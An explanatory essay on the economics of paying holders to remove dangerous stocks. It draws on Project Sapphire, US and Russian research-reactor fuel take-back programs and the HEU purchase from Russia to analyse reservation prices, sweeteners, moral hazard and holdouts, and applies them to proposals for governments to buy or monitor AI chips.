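# Paying to remove dangerous stock: prices, moral hazard and holdouts, from nuclear material to AI chips

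## What it means to pay for removal

A removal program is an organised effort to take a dangerous stock away from its holders or make it harmless where it is. Some programs compel holders to give up the stock, and others pay them in money or aid. One well-documented payment began in 1993, when Vitaly Mette, who ran the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy in Almaty. That was enough for dozens of nuclear warheads, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. In Statecraft's interview *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*, Weber says the first hint came when his car mechanic asked whether he would be interested in buying some uranium. After months of dinners, vodka and one hunting trip, a go-between passed him a slip of paper giving the quantity (600 kilograms), the isotope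 (U-235) and the enrichment (90%).

The buyer was the United States government, which by Weber's account had never bought such a stock before. The holder is harder to identify. Mette had the warehouse, but Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, traces the offer to the top of the Kazakh government, which settled on the United States as a safe buyer and used Mette to pass the word informally. In Allegar (2020), *Operation Sapphire*, Janet Bogue, another diplomat at the embassy, recalls the science minister raising the matter with a colleague of hers after a day's skiing. The accounts disagree about who spoke first, but they agree on what matters for a price, which is that the Kazakh state wanted to part with the uranium and nobody could lawfully take it without the state's consent. A holder is whoever controls the stock and must either agree to give it up or be compelled to. Others may still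 make a claim, as when a low-level official at Russia's atomic energy agency asked for a cut of the proceeds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995).

### Uranium and chips

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share, and down-blending lowers it again by dilution. Uranium below 20% U-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) and is the ordinary fuel of power reactors. The fuel pellets that Ulba makes contain between 1.6% and 4.4%, according to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the higher grades can be used in weapons. Mixing one kilogram of uranium at 90% with about 23 kilograms of natural uranium gives about 24 kilograms of fuel at 4.4%. Recovering weapons material from that fuel would require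 an enrichment plant.

Plenty of HEU lies outside weapons programs. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors that ran on it, often to civilian sites whose designers had not thought much about security. Soviet planners meant the Ulba stock for submarine fuel, but the project ended and the uranium stayed behind. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *After Action report*, the American technicians who later packed it found roughly 2,200 kilograms of metal, oxide pellets, fuel rods and residues, containing roughly 600 kilograms of U-235 and spread over 1,032 containers.

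A stock that nobody uses can still be dangerous, because making the material is the hard part of making a bomb. *Global Cleanout* (Bleek, 2004) calls obtaining HEU or plutonium the greatest single obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and a thief or illicit buyer can overcome it in one step. Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official who led the American team, told the Manassas Journal Messenger that about 200 kilograms of the Ulba uranium was almost pure metal that needed next to no processing (*U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*). HEU that has never been inside a reactor also emits too little radiation to protect it from theft. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994) that the workers who handled the shielded material received a dose of about 15 millirem, compared with a normal everyday exposure of 170.

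Conditions at Ulba made theft easier still. Staff tracked the uranium by hand in paper books, with no chemical assays or radiation sensors, according to The Moscow Times' *How U.S. Tackled Uranium Transfer*, and they had gone months without pay. In a July 1994 cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), American diplomats in Moscow warned that unpaid nuclear workers made theft more likely. None of this is evidence of a plot. Defense Secretary William Perry said he knew of no group that had targeted the uranium, though Starr spoke of information that Iran knew about the plant.

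The other stock, AI chips, is much newer. Lawfare describes these as the specialised processors, such as graphics processing units, that data centers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a familiar example, and analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. The case for having governments buy AI chips comes from people who want to limit how powerful AI systems become. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years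 to reach the limit, while a cluster of 100,000 would take less than three hours.

Such a limit means little unless inspectors know where the large clusters are. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even if the chips already sold will soon be a small fraction of the total, because the risk depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring. This seems right as far as it goes, since a hidden cluster trains just as fast whether or not somebody else has built a bigger one. Scher and colleagues would therefore move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Owners would mostly keep title to their chips, and outright government purchase would be one of several inducements. They acknowledge that the proposal is a draft and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

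MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a successor to the nuclear nonproliferation agreements. The comparison holds for the people who possess uranium or chips, who must decide what to do when a government offers to pay, or when they suspect it soon will. The objects themselves have little in common. For example, a chip in a data center earns money every hour, while stored highly enriched uranium earns nothing.

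### What the holder will accept

The reservation price is the lowest payment, in money or other goods, for which a holder will part with the stock. It has four parts:

reservation price = value in use + resale value + bargaining value − cost of keeping

Value in use is what the holder expects to gain by using the stock. It was close to nothing for Kazakhstan, whose government had decided against a nuclear path and, as Kassenova puts it, had no use for the material. For the owner of a working chip, value in use may make up most of the price.

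Resale value is what some other buyer would pay. Uranium burned as fuel can't also be sold, so the first two terms must together describe the holder's single best plan, to avoid counting anything twice. Resale value also depends on which buyers the holder is willing to deal with. Air & Space Forces Magazine supposed that Kazakhstan could have made billions of dollars on the black market. That figure isn't based on an actual bid, and Weber recalled a market full of swindlers offering samples of less than a gram. The Kazakhs also did not want to sell to states seeking a bomb, so most of those billions should not be counted. According to Bogue, the minister asked for a quiet deal so that nobody would start "bidding for it", which a seller who cared only about the price would have wanted.

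Bargaining value is the aid, attention, security promises or better later offer that possession brings the holder in dealings with others. It is the easiest part to get wrong. It includes what the holder would expect to gain after turning down today's offer, but not any extra the holder can get from today's buyer, which is part of the price negotiation discussed below.

The total is reduced by what the holder spends on storage, guards and accounting, and by its worry about having something that dangerous neighbours want. Perry called guarding the uranium a great drain on Kazakhstan's resources. He also insisted that the Kazakhs had guarded it properly, but when Weber visited in March 1994, he saw an antique padlock and a single guard with a pistol. Weber's account is more believable, because Perry was speaking in public with Kazakhstan's ambassador beside him, and Starr, his own official,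 later said that the team had found the material vulnerable. The difference affects the price, because only what the holder actually spends or fears can lower it. A holder who neglects a stock saves money and leaves most of the risk to other people.

If the cost of keeping is larger than the other three parts together, the reservation price is negative, and the holder would pay somebody to take the stock away.

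### When a deal is possible

Suppose an institute has 100 kilograms of HEU. It expects to get $2 million worth of research from the material, could then sell it to a fuel company for $7 million, and thinks that having it will attract $6 million in foreign aid. Security will cost $5 million. The institute's reservation price is 2 + 7 + 6 − 5, or $10 million.

A foreign government estimates a 1% chance that thieves will get hold of the same stock and cause $4 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $40 million. If removal brings that chance to zero, a deal is possible, because the government gains from any price below $40 million and the institute gains from any price above its reservation price of $10 million.

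The $30 million gap is the surplus, which the two sides could split in any proportion. At a price of $12 million the government keeps $28 million of it and the institute $2 million; at $38 million the government keeps $2 million and the institute $28 million. The split depends partly on how patient each side is and what it knows. The institute knows its own reservation price better than the government does and has an incentive to overstate it. Something similar happened with the Ulba uranium. Kazakhstan, Starr said, asked for more than market value and got a package of aid as well.

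Either end of the price range can move. If a rival buyer would pay the institute $45 million, rather than the fuel company's $7 million, the reservation price rises to $48 million. That is more than the harm avoided, so no price suits both sides. If packing and transport cost $3 million, the most the government should pay for the stock falls to $37 million. A cheaper way to prevent the same harm lowers that ceiling further. If $15 million spent on better guards would make the stock just as safe, the government has no reason to spend more than that on removal. Starr's team considered improving security at Ulba instead, but rejected it because the plant would have needed a large investment and regular upkeep payments, and Washington could never have been sure how secure the uranium was.

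The buyer's figure for expected harm is also a matter of judgment, far more so than it appears in the example, where it rests on a given 1%. Bogue recalled that officials in Washington at first wanted nothing to do with the Ulba uranium, because they thought that it would be expensive and that Kazakhstan could look after it. She and her colleagues responded by getting out a map and pointing to Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iraq, which was in effect an argument about how high the 1% should be.

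### What payment might encourage

The example so far has one buyer, one holder and one stock of fixed size. Now suppose that three more institutes hold 100 kilograms of HEU each, and that the government, after its first purchase, announces it will pay $100,000 a kilogram.

The director of the first institute hears of the plan early and acquires another 50 kilograms to collect the extra $5 million. This is moral hazard, which means acquiring or keeping more of a dangerous stock because one expects to be paid for giving it up. The second institute sells its 100 kilograms and spends the proceeds on fresh HEU. This is replacement, which means using the payment to acquire new stock of the same kind. The third institute refuses to sell. It is a holdout, a holder who turns down an offer that others accept. Its scientists may need the uranium for their work, or its director may expect a higher offer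 next year, and the buyer may be unable to tell which.

Moral hazard arises when owners expect to be paid for removal, so it can cause harm before anyone pays them. Replacement occurs when sellers use the payment to acquire new stock, which can happen even if nobody expected the payment. A holdout causes harm by keeping existing stock in place, even without adding to it.

Worries of this kind date back to the Kazakh purchase. Weber said the main argument at the Department of Energy against buying the uranium was that the United States would "create a market" for such material. His interviewer compared this to paying ransom for kidnap victims. Weber accepted the comparison but said that if people were selling uranium, he wanted them to come to the United States first. When the purchase became public, a reporter asked Perry whether the country was now open for business. Perry said it was not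 seeking to repeat the purchase, but that the same reasons would apply if an identical case came up. That last remark could have encouraged holders of such material elsewhere.

The two main objections to paying for removal concern what holders learn to expect. One is that payment leads holders to accumulate more, so a program meant to shrink a dangerous stock may enlarge it. The other is that payment leads holders to wait for a better offer, so the stock stays in place longer and costs more to remove. Both objections can be raised against buying AI chips as readily as against buying uranium, and both are consistent with a single purchase being a good bargain.

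## How removal programs have set the price

Holders' expectations depend partly on what earlier holders got, which has varied greatly. Operators of Japanese research reactors paid the United States tens of millions of dollars to take back used fuel, while Russia earned billions by selling uranium from its warheads. The reservation price was negative for the Japanese operators and well above zero for Russia.

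### The holder pays

Since 1996 the US Department of Energy has taken back fuel that the United States exported to foreign research reactors. Operators in high-income countries pay a fee. Operators elsewhere pay no fee, and the department covers most of their transport costs. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), the fee was then at most $4,500 per kilogram of highly enriched uranium fuel and $3,750 to $4,500 per kilogram of low-enriched uranium fuel, depending on where in the United States the fuel went. The department generally charged less for low-enriched fuel because it did not want to penalise operators who had converted their reactors to it.

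Operators paid to hand over weapons-usable uranium fuel because most of it had already been used in a reactor and was now radioactive waste that they had to put somewhere. The department set its fee to compete with the main alternative, commercial reprocessing, which prepares used fuel for final disposal. An operator will pay up to the cost of its next cheapest way of getting rid of the fuel.

The rate also understates the price per kilogram of uranium, because it applies to the total mass of the fuel. By 2004 Japanese operators had paid $36.9 million to return 835 kilograms of enriched uranium, or about $44,000 a kilogram. Fees from all countries came to $97.3 million and covered 84% of the department's spending on the program, although that spending did not include permanent disposal.

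Of the 34 countries that had received American HEU, only 11 had sent all of it back. Another 12 had signed contracts to do so or were arranging their own disposal, and the other 11 had no plans to return all of it. The department's inspector general expected the program to recover only about half of the eligible HEU, partly because participation was voluntary.

The fee seems to have had little to do with this. GAO found that it may have mattered in some rich countries, such as Austria, where a university wanted to return its HEU but could not afford the transport. Abolishing the fee would not have covered that bill. Mexico and Jamaica, which would have paid no fee, had reactors with enough HEU to run for many years, and converting them meant buying new fuel and throwing away old fuel that still worked. Reactors in Iran and Pakistan had already converted, but informal diplomatic approaches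 about their leftover HEU failed. Abolishing the fee would have made no difference in these four countries.

GAO nevertheless advised the department to consider lower fees for HEU, along with other incentives, and to look at raising the fee for LEU. Officials were already discussing offers of free replacement fuel, or research grants for operators who agreed to shut down. The department accepted the advice but later doubled the maximum fee for HEU. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Revised Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2012) raised the LEU rate to $5,625 a kilogram at once and $7,500 in 2014. It raised the HEU rate to $6,750 in 2014 and $9,000 in 2016. It also set a new minimum of $200,000 per shipment, so an operator shipping ten kilograms of fuel would pay $20,000 a kilogram.

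The agency raised the fee, which had not changed for 16 years, because its own costs had risen dramatically. It phased in the increases to give operators time to find the money. Operators also had a reason to ship early, since anyone who shipped HEU before 2014 paid the old rate.

### Free removal

A second program sends Soviet-supplied fuel back to Russia. The United States pays for transport and disposal. The operator pays nothing, but it must close its reactor or convert it to LEU.

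The first shipment came from the Vinca Institute outside Belgrade in August 2002. The institute held 48 kilograms of unused uranium fuel enriched to 80%, in 5,046 small cylinders, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The US State Department spent about $2 million on transport and some research into diluting the material. In exchange for Serbia's participation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, contributed $5 million to deal with safety and environmental problems at the building where the institute kept the uranium. That $5 million was a sweetener, meaning aid, equipment, fuel, sanctions relief or political recognition that a buyer offers instead of cash or on top of it. Serbia paid nothing for the removal, while the two funders spent about $146,000 per kilogram.

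Most shipments of unused fuel cost much less, typically about $400,000 according to GAO, and by late 2004 five countries had sent back a total of roughly 100 kilograms. Spent fuel costs more to ship because it is radioactive and needs heavy containers. Russia estimated $5.7 million for the first such shipment, from Uzbekistan, and would not agree to a fixed fee for later ones because its own costs might rise. American officials said the Russian charges included no profit. Still, Russia had considerable power over the price, since the United States had promised that it or a third party would pay and the program offered no other destination for the fuel.

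By 2017 the Russian program had collected nearly 2,160 kilograms of HEU from 14 countries, compared with nearly 1,200 kilograms for the older American program, according to the James Martin Center. The two programs dealt with different reactors and governments, and the American one was also free for poorer countries, so price alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Selling warhead uranium as reactor fuel

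In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads after Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993 covering 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) over 20 years. In late 1998, in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, Neff estimated that the agreement was worth $12 billion to Moscow, or $24,000 per kilogram of HEU.

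In *Energy from Bombs*, Timbie (2004) describes the deal from his position as a senior adviser at the State Department. The US government originally planned to run its own enrichment plants less and pay Russia the money this saved, mainly on electricity. The price was therefore based on the cost of making fuel and took no account of the uranium's danger. The negotiators left the price until last, settling in May 1993 on $82.10 per separative work unit (SWU), the unit in which companies measure and sell enrichment. The buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then a new government company, and the seller was Tenex, the trading arm of Russia's atomic energy ministry. The US government did not let USEC sign until January 1994, when a separate deal promised Ukraine compensation for the uranium in its warheads.

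Making a kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.4% U-235 takes about ten kilograms of natural uranium and six SWU of enrichment. At the contract prices, the uranium was worth $284 and the enrichment $496, or $780 in total. Power companies usually buy the two separately. They send natural uranium to an enricher, pay for the enrichment and get fuel-grade uranium back. When USEC supplied a customer with Russian material instead, it collected its normal enrichment fee and paid Russia for the SWU. The customer's ten kilograms of natural uranium stayed unused at USEC and were in effect Russia's, because Russian uranium had replaced them.

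USEC did not pay Russia for the natural uranium. The contract allowed USEC to wait until it used or sold the uranium, or possibly until 2013. USEC had no use for it, and could not sell it because of an older trade dispute. In 1991 American uranium producers and enrichment workers had accused the Soviet Union of dumping, or selling below fair value, and the Commerce Department had responded with a duty of about 116%. The department suspended the case in 1992 in return for a quota on Russian natural uranium. The quota was zero whenever the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that. Russia was therefore receiving about two-thirds of the value of the fuel it delivered.

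In 1996 Congress gave Russia title to the leftover uranium, with a quota for American sales that would rise from about 4% of the market in 1998 to 37% in 2009, and told the Energy Department to buy what had piled up in the first two years. Russia still needed a buyer who could hold uranium until the quota grew. In June 1998 it reached a preliminary agreement with three Western companies, Cameco, Cogema and Nukem, but the agreement collapsed within weeks. USEC was about to become a private company, and potential investors had learned that it planned to sell large stocks of uranium that the Energy Department had given it. Forecasts of uranium prices fell by as much as 40%, and the three companies backed away from the floor price they had accepted. Russia held up deliveries. In September President Yeltsin told President Clinton that he was going to announce the end of the whole purchase, but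 Clinton talked him out of it.

The two governments and the companies settled the dispute in March 1999. The Energy Department bought the uranium left over from 1997 and 1998, agreed to keep it off the market for ten years and set aside a similar amount of its own. The companies got an option to buy most of the later uranium at a price based on published market prices, with a floor. Russia could take home whatever the companies did not want. The department paid $325 million, or about $31 a kilogram, for the 10,500 tonnes. The market price was then about $25, by Neff's figures, and nearer $15 for a buyer who would have to hold the uranium for years. So even this sale of an ordinary commodity at "market value" needed a payment well above the market price to continue.

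The enrichment price caused trouble too. In 1996 USEC had agreed to a five-year price schedule that rose with inflation, but market prices then fell. By 1999 it was due to pay $88.90 per SWU including transport, more than it could charge in new contracts. Neff calculated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the Russian purchase collapsed, and he expected it to push for lower prices and smaller deliveries. USEC did ask the government for compensation in late 1999, but dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements. According to Timbie, USEC preferred to manage the flow of Russian fuel into its market rather than compete with another company that managed it.

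In 2002 the parties replaced the fixed schedule with a formula. Each year's price would be a discount from an index of published market prices, averaged over three years to smooth out swings. The parties could adjust the formula so that Russia received at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013, the sum expected at the start. This gave Russia some protection against a long slump, though the price it received each year still depended on the market.

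By Timbie's count, the US government spent half a billion dollars on natural uranium. The original plan was for the fuel to come at no net cost to the American taxpayer, which is how the National Security Archive describes it. The government did own the uranium afterwards, but it had promised not to sell much of it for a decade. The purchase was still cheap for what it achieved. Neff wrote that removing so many weapons for less than the price of one B-1 bomber would be money well spent.

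Russia would still have an estimated 770 tonnes of HEU after blending down the first 500, and Washington later tried to get it to blend down more by offering access to the American uranium market. *How Much More Bomb Uranium Will Russia Blend Down?* (Zarate, 2008) describes a law sponsored by Senator Pete Domenici that offered Russia 20% of that market after 2013 if it finished the original 500 tonnes, and 25% if it agreed to blend down another 300.

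The extra five percentage points were worth less than they sound. Timbie's figures imply that American reactors used about 12 million SWU a year, so 5% would be 600,000 SWU, or roughly $55 million in annual sales at the 2002 price. The profit would have been smaller, and a separate agreement already envisaged lifting the limits after 2020. Russian officials had also privately told Zarate's sources or others in Washington that they regarded their HEU as a strategic resource that might one day fuel a new type of reactor, which made a slightly larger quota a weak offer.

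### What a kilogram is worth

The contract prices make it possible to value a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium as a commercial product. Enrichment splits natural uranium into a richer product and a poorer remainder, known as tails. Let *p*, *f* and *t* be the share of U-235 in the product, the natural uranium feed and the tails. Since no U-235 disappears, the feed needed for one kilogram of product is:

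F = (p − t) / (f − t)

The enrichment work, in SWU, is:

S = V(p) + (F − 1) × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

For uranium at 90%, p is 0.90 and f is 0.00711. We take t as 0.003 because tails of 0.3% reproduce the contract's price of $780 for reactor fuel. By the formulas, each kilogram of 90% uranium requires 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. At $28.50 per kilogram of uranium feed and $82.10 per SWU, the total is about $22,000.

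These are early-1990s prices. Each $10 increase in the price of natural uranium adds about $2,200 to the kilogram's value, and each $10 increase in the price of a SWU adds about $1,900. If both cost $200, the kilogram would be worth about $82,000.

The $22,000 is what it would cost to make the HEU again, but a seller who turns it into fuel gets less. Blending the kilogram with natural uranium gives about 24 kilograms of reactor fuel, worth roughly $18,000 after subtracting the cost of the natural uranium. But that fuel would contain too much U-234 and U-236, two unwanted isotopes, to meet international specifications. Russia therefore diluted its HEU with uranium it had enriched to 1.5% for the purpose, which took about 133 SWU for every kilogram of HEU. Paying for that enrichment at the contract price lowers the net value to about $13,000. Timbie concedes that this is an inefficient way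 to make reactor fuel and makes sense only for getting rid of HEU.

A buyer who wants a bomb has no reason to base an offer on the uranium's commercial value. Defense Secretary Perry said the 600 kilograms from Kazakhstan were enough for more than 20 weapons, or about 30 kilograms each. At the commercial value of $22,000 a kilogram, the uranium for one weapon would cost $660,000. No reliable black-market price exists, but a government that would otherwise have to build an enrichment plant would surely pay more than that. If it were willing to spend $60 million on the uranium for one weapon, it would pay $2 million a kilogram, about 90 times the commercial value.

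A third figure can be estimated from the harm avoided. Suppose removing the whole Kazakh stock lowered the chance of a nuclear explosion by one in a thousand, and an explosion would cost $100 billion. Removal would then be worth $100 million, or about $167,000 a kilogram. Both inputs are guesses, and a more worried official could easily defend a value ten times as large.

A price can therefore be above market value and still be a bargain. A buyer who pays $50,000 a kilogram in this example pays more than twice the commercial value but less than a third of the harm avoided. The same was true in Serbia, where the 48 kilograms were worth less than $1 million commercially and the foundation's contribution alone was $5 million. The price a bomb-seeker would pay was irrelevant in Kazakhstan's case because its government did not want to sell to such a buyer.

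### The price of Project Sapphire

The United States bought the Ulba uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 at a negotiated price, with no price list to work from. Neither government has published the sum. At the Department of Defense briefing, Perry said only that Kazakhstan was getting an agreed package of compensation. The money came from two existing programs, Nunn-Lugar, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, and the State Department's Freedom Support Act, which would help repair the damage from Soviet nuclear tests. The airlift added about $3 million.

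Other sources give only estimates. PBS gave a range of $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) reported estimates of $15 million to $30 million. Laumulin, who had worked in the Kazakh foreign ministry, thought that official sources were inflating the figure and that the real total was under $20 million. A Pentagon source in Time's *Arms Control* put the price at about $100 million in cash and other assistance. RFE/RL, writing more than 30 years later, said only that the sum was believed to be tens of millions.

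| Estimate | Total | Per kilogram (600 kg) | Multiple of $22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS | $10–20 million | $17,000–33,000 | 0.8–1.5 |
| Range reported by Laumulin | $15–30 million | $25,000–50,000 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Time | about $100 million | $167,000 | 7.6 |

The lower estimates are more believable because they come from separate sources, roughly agree, and fit Jeffrey Starr's recollection that Kazakhstan asked for more than market value. According to Laumulin, Russian experts in 1994 put the total Nunn-Lugar money for Kazakhstan's disarmament at $99,960,000. This is a guess, but the Pentagon source or the reporter may well have mistaken that total for the price of the uranium, which would explain why the $100 million figure is so far from the rest.

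The accounts also disagree about how much of the payment was money. Laumulin wrote that it was really equipment and humanitarian aid, so an exact dollar figure had no real meaning. Kassenova, writing later, says that the State Department reimbursed the Ulba plant for the uranium and that part of the compensation came in kind. Medical centres at Ulba and around the old Semipalatinsk test site received help. The plant got equipment for guarding and tracking its remaining nuclear material, several government agencies got computers, and the National Nuclear Center got patrol vehicles, photographic equipment and medical supplies. The payment was most likely worth between $10 million and $30 million, with some cash for the plant and a large share in goods.

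### Why buyers offer goods

Cash is normally worth more to a holder than equipment of the same price, because the holder can spend $1 million on a $1 million scanner or on something it wants more. A buyer therefore needs a reason to offer sweeteners such as equipment instead of cash.

One is the law. Officials can spend public money only on what the legislature has approved, and in 1994 Congress had already approved aid for disarmament and for the former Soviet states. Paying Kazakhstan out of those funds avoided a public fight over buying bomb material. The $325 million for Russia's natural uranium needed its own appropriation, and White House officials resisted the idea for months. Creditors can also seize cash. In 2000 Noga, a Swiss company that had won an arbitration award against Russia, went to court in New York and Kentucky, apparently to get at the uranium payments and Russia's uranium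 stored in the United States. Russia stopped deliveries until a US presidential order protected both. But the law can block sweeteners too. According to GAO, the operators of an Israeli research reactor were interested in converting to LEU. Free fuel was an obvious incentive, but the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, forbade sending it.

Both sides cared how the deal looked. American officials did not want to be seen creating a market in HEU, and a shipment of computers and medical supplies has no obvious price per kilogram for the next seller to quote. Kazakhstan wanted to show that it was, as Laumulin puts it, a dedicated supporter of nonproliferation, which is easier for a country that receives aid than for one that sells bomb material. But without an official figure, a later holder could just as easily have believed the $100 million.

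Goods can also be worth more to the holder than they cost the buyer. Suppose a laboratory would pay $3 million for a set of radiation monitors that it can't get at home, and a foreign government can supply them for $1 million. Offering the monitors reduces the cash the laboratory will demand by $3 million, so the buyer saves $2 million. This works only if the laboratory could not have bought the monitors with the cash, for example because they need an export licence or foreign technicians. Market access is an extreme case, because a holder such as Russia cannot buy it anywhere and granting it costs the buyer's treasury nothing. But as Timbie says of the purchase from Russia, a small number of American companies and workers bore the cost of the extra security that everyone enjoyed.

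Some goods given as payment also benefit the buyer. The equipment for tracking material at Ulba made the plant's remaining stock safer, which Washington wanted anyway. Neff makes a similar point about the money for Russia, which went to the closed cities where people had built the Soviet arsenal. Weapons material or expertise was most likely to leak from those cities, and the money also led Russia to admit American inspectors.

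Finally, the people who negotiate for a country may care a great deal about who within it gets paid. Cash tends to end up in the national treasury, while a patrol vehicle stays with the agency that receives it. In Kazakhstan, the nuclear scientists wanted to save their institutes from the economic collapse, and nationalist members of parliament wanted more help for people near the test site. The Sapphire package had something for both, but it probably did not win any votes because the operation was secret until the uranium had left.

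The Russian purchase shows the same thing with larger sums. Payments for enrichment went to the atomic energy ministry, but the natural uranium was a state asset, like gold. This may help explain why the ministry signed a contract with prompt payment for enrichment and deferred payment for the uranium. In a 1994 cable published by the National Security Archive, American diplomats warned that the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, put his ministry's interests above the country's. By 2000 the income from the warhead uranium had become part of the federal budget, and Tenex tried to add a small amount of newly made fuel to the deal. One attraction, Timbie notes, was that the new fuel would bring in separate revenue. The United States objected because buying it would not remove any HEU.

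A holder can be paid cash when it hands over the uranium, but sweeteners such as equipment and aid often arrive later, if at all, after it has given up what it was bargaining with. According to Laumulin, compensation worth about $20 million had still not arrived nearly a year after the planes left Kazakhstan. He added that much of the wider Nunn-Lugar aid depended on future votes in the US Congress. A holder who knows this history would be sensible to ask for more compensation or insist on getting some of it in advance.

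## When an expected payment leads holders to acquire more

A holder that knows what earlier holders received can ask a higher price for the stock it already has, or acquire more stock to sell.

### The four premises

The objection that payment leads holders to accumulate more rests on four premises:

1. Holders expect a payment.
2. The payment rises with the amount they hold.
3. The expected payment covers the cost of a further unit, net of that unit's value in use.
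4. Holders can still acquire units that will qualify.

When all four are true, a holder gains by acquiring one more unit, because:

value in use + (chance of being paid × price) > cost

Value in use is what the holder gets from the unit before giving it up. The price is the extra payment for that one unit, and the cost includes storing and guarding it until the buyer comes.

Suppose an institute director hears that a government will soon pay $100,000 a kilogram for HEU. Fresh HEU costs $80,000 a kilogram, and the institute can do $20,000 worth of research with each kilogram before handing it over. The expected payment has to cover the remaining $60,000, so the director has a reason to acquire more if he or she thinks the chance of payment is above 60%. A false rumour of a purchase could therefore enlarge the stock as much as a true one.

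If the research were worth $90,000 a kilogram, the director would buy the uranium anyway. That would not be moral hazard, and a government that later paid to remove the uranium would get a real reduction. The program causes a purchase only when the unit costs more than its value in use but less than that value plus the expected payment.

The average price per unit can be a misleading measure of the incentive to acquire more. If the government offered every institute a flat $5 million for whatever highly enriched uranium (HEU) it had, an institute that already had some would earn nothing extra by acquiring another 50 kilograms, but an institute with none would have a reason to get a little.

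The same condition applies when a holder keeps stock it would otherwise have used up or thrown away. The cost is then whatever the holder gives up by keeping it.

Holders can replace the stock they sell when none of the four premises holds. A laboratory that could not afford fresh HEU may buy some with the proceeds from its old stock, even if it is certain that nobody will ever pay again.

### What a program really removes

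Suppose a government buys 1,000 units of some dangerous stock at $10,000 each, and 300 of them exist only because holders expected the payment. The government has spent $10 million, but holders have only 700 fewer units than they would have had without the program. Each unit of that reduction cost about $14,300, or 43% more than the purchase price.

In general, the real cost of removing a unit is the price divided by the share of purchased units that would have existed anyway. If a fifth of the purchased units exist because of the program, the real cost is 25% above the price, and if half do, it is double. If removing a unit prevents $20,000 worth of harm, the government in this example still comes out ahead as long as fewer than half of the units it buys exist because of the program.

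The warehouse count leaves out two other losses. Holders may acquire stock in the hope of a payment and then fail to sell it. If they had acquired 400 extra units and the government had run out of money after buying 300 of them, they would still hold the other 100, and the net reduction would be 600. Sellers may also replace what they sold. If they then spent part of their $10 million on 200 new units, the reduction would fall to 400, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. That is more than the harm avoided, so the government would have done better to buy nothing.

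Even extra units that the government does collect are dangerous in the meantime, since a thief can take them before the trucks arrive.

### Why full compensation encourages too much investment

Economists worked out much of the theory by thinking about land. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state will take a plot to build a road. The owner could spend $100,000 on a house that would be worth $150,000 if it stayed up. On average the house is worth $75,000, less than it costs, so building it is a waste. An owner who expected no compensation would leave the plot empty, but if the state pays full value for whatever it takes, the owner gets $150,000 either way and builds.

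Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that whenever the state's decision to take land does not depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing leads them to invest the amount that is best for everyone taken together, and paying in full does not. When owners can influence the decision, neither rule achieves this in general. For example, an owner who expects no compensation might build a house just to make the plot too valuable for the state to take. Holders in removal programs can also influence the decision, because buyers look for large and dangerous stocks. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about full payment, but it does not show that the right payment is zero.

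Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the result for land. In Miceli's model, landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires, and they invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. The model applies poorly to a government buying uranium abroad, because the holder has no vote on the buyer's budget.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) extends the case against compensation to all changes in government policy. A manufacturer that thinks the state may ban its product has a reason to build a smaller factory. If the ban is a good idea, that caution is useful, and a promise of compensation removes it. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1989) adds private insurance to the analysis and still finds government relief inefficient, because it shields people from some of the effects of their own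 actions. Adler's *Legal Transitions* points out that this reasoning might even justify applying a new rule retroactively.

Kaplow's argument assumes that the state can make holders bear the loss. The United States could not lawfully take the Ulba uranium, and refusing to pay would have left it behind an antique padlock. The payment also could not have influenced the Soviet planners who sent the uranium to Ulba, since they had already made that decision and did not expect the United States to buy it. The purchase could have encouraged accumulation only by holders who heard about it afterwards.

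An expected policy can also change when people buy durable goods. *Guns, Latrines, and Land Reform* (Kremer and Willis, 2016) models people who choose whether and when to buy such a good. If they expect no policy, they buy once the yearly benefit reaches the yearly interest on the price. At 5% interest, someone would buy a $500 gun once having it was worth $25 a year. If a political party promises a tax on guns, some people who would have waited will buy before it starts, and if the delay is long enough, these early purchases can do more harm than the tax prevents. Kremer and Willis note that American gun sales reached their highest level in two decades after the Sandy Hook shootings, which had led to calls for gun control.

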